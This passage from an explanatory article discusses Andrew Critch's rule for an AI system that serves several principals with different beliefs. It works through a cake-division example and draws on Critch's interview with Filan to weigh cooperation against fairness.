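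Speculation can also prevent a market from collapsing. When sellers know more than buyers about the quality of what they sell, buyers may fear that the quality is low and stop buying. In a model by Brunnermeier and colleagues, optimistic buyers prevent this, and everyone's combined gain is higher whichever reasonable belief is used to measure it.

Critch's weight-shifting rule similarly gives principals a reason to predict well. Ben would be wise to study past cakes before he tells the robot his prior. If Ann and Ben learn more about damp, this will help them both, because they will choose better repairs. But if they only learn more about the colors of cakes, each has spent effort on winning a larger share of the same cakes.

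In his interview with Filan, Critch says that the stock market rewards people and institutions for becoming better at prediction, but that it also gives a lot of resources to those who already predict well and leaves out people who have no powerful institution to help them.

### Cooperation and fairness

Critch does not recommend his own rule, telling Filan, "I don't think that's how you should do things." He uses their interview as an example. Suppose the guest assumes the recording software is safe, while the host knows its maker has no respect for privacy. Both are happy to go ahead. The guest later discovers that the company has kept recordings of his neighbors, and realizes he has lost a bet. With an AI system that runs for years, a principal with inaccurate beliefs would lose a small bet at every step.

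Critch nevertheless sees a reason to allow such bets, since people are more likely to join a plan that includes every gain they see. But if they join because of a bet, the person with the wrong beliefs bears the loss later. He calls this a trade-off between cooperation and fairness.

In the cake example, suppose Ann and Ben could each get 22 without the robot. If the robot always halves the cake, they get 20 each, so neither will join. Each expects 27 from the bet, so both will join it, but one of them will end up with nothing. They could protect the loser by having the robot give that person half the cake with probability 0.7. The loser then gets 14 on average and the winner gets 23. Each of them still expects 0.9 × 23 + 0.1 × 14 = 22.1, which is just enough to make them join.

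Under any shared belief, however, they would have been better off apart. They have 44 between them without the robot and 30 with it, or 37 if they protect the loser. Critch concedes something similar about the guest, who might rightly have declined the interview if he had known about the software.

His argument for cooperation is stronger when failure also hurts people outside the negotiations. He worries that companies or countries with separate AI systems will end up fighting, over technical standards or with weapons. If two governments count only their own prospects, the 22 for each leaves out most of the people whom a war would kill. A bet that gets the governments to cooperate could then be worth making despite the loser's loss, but this argument depends on the harm of war and not on the gains that the governments expect from the bet.

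When Filan asked how the research might do harm, Critch imagined someone simply running the formula. Everyone would sign up because the arrangement looked good by their own beliefs, and some of them would do very badly. He would rather the institutions governing such a system shared their information first. He said he had no theorem for the right balance between getting everyone to join and making the arrangement fair.
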